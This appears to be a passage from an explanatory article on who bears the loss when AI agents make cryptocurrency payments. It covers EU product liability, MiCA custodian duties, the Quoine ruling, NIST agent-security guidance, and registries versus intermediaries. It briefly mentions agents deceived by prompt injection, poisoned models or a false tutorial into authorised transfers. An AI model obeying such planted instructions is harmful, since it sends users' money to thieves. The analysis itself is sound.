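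Gong points out that the legal principal is still a person or an institution, even when software chooses the action. An agent may also rely on a model, a data provider, a wallet company and other agents, so somebody has to be able to show whether each important step stayed within the user's instructions, not just whether the account was authorised. Logs of the agent's context, simulation results and signed payment conditions would provide that evidence. Without them the user may be unable to prove anything, though they don't determine who is liable.

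The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. But individuals can claim compensation only for death and injury, damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. The directive's recitals state that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. The directive therefore usually won't cover losses from a bad swap or a payment to a thief, although a victim may still have a claim under contract or national law. If defective software deletes the only copy of a private key, it destroys data, and courts would have to decide whether compensation includes the value of the tokens.

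A separate EU proposal on AI liability would not have been limited in the same way, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Most US states also restrict product liability claims for purely economic loss, so victims rely mainly on contract, negligence and consumer law.

Wallet companies have a clearer duty in the EU if they hold customers' cryptocurrency. Under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, a custodian is liable for tokens lost through an incident attributable to it, up to their market value when the loss occurred. This liability would cover many thefts of keys from the custodian's servers. It is less likely to cover a user's loss if their agent was deceived into making a properly authorised request, and it doesn't apply to a wallet whose owner holds the key.

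Courts may also refuse to cancel a mistaken trade. In 2017 a fault at the exchange Quoine led automated programs to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that Quoine had no right to reverse them. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court considered what their programmer had known. That test is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer can't foresee each decision.

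Official guidance has focused on preventing losses. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents, including against prompt injection and poisoned models. In February it published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling what they are authorised to do. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary. It could influence what a court regards as reasonable care, but it doesn't determine who reimburses a victim.

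### Open registries or regulated intermediaries

Supporters of open registries can argue that a new agent should be able to offer a service without a bank's permission. Anyone can inspect the records or build a better scoring system, and an agent's history isn't lost if one company closes its account. Regulated finance admits new participants much more slowly. Gong's list of steps before an agent could act there includes identity checks, anti-money-laundering screening, account opening, a review of outsourcing and agreement on liability. He expects agents to be tried first in decentralised finance because software can already use it, but adds that this doesn't make it safer.

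The argument for intermediaries is that clients can find them after something goes wrong. A licensed custodian is identifiable, has a regulator and money to pay claims, and can refuse suspicious transfers. But it can also turn away honest customers, charge fees too high for ten-cent payments, or fail and lose many users' money. Its checks establish who owns an agent but don't guarantee that the agent will resist a false tutorial.

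The choice can depend on the amount at risk, and the drafts of ERC-8004 call for security in proportion to it. For a ten-cent data purchase from a capped wallet, an open registry is useful as a directory, and its ratings hardly matter because the cap already limits the loss. For a $5,000 purchase, current ratings are too easy to fake, and an owner who can't afford the loss would benefit more from an intermediary that has agreed in writing to cover it.
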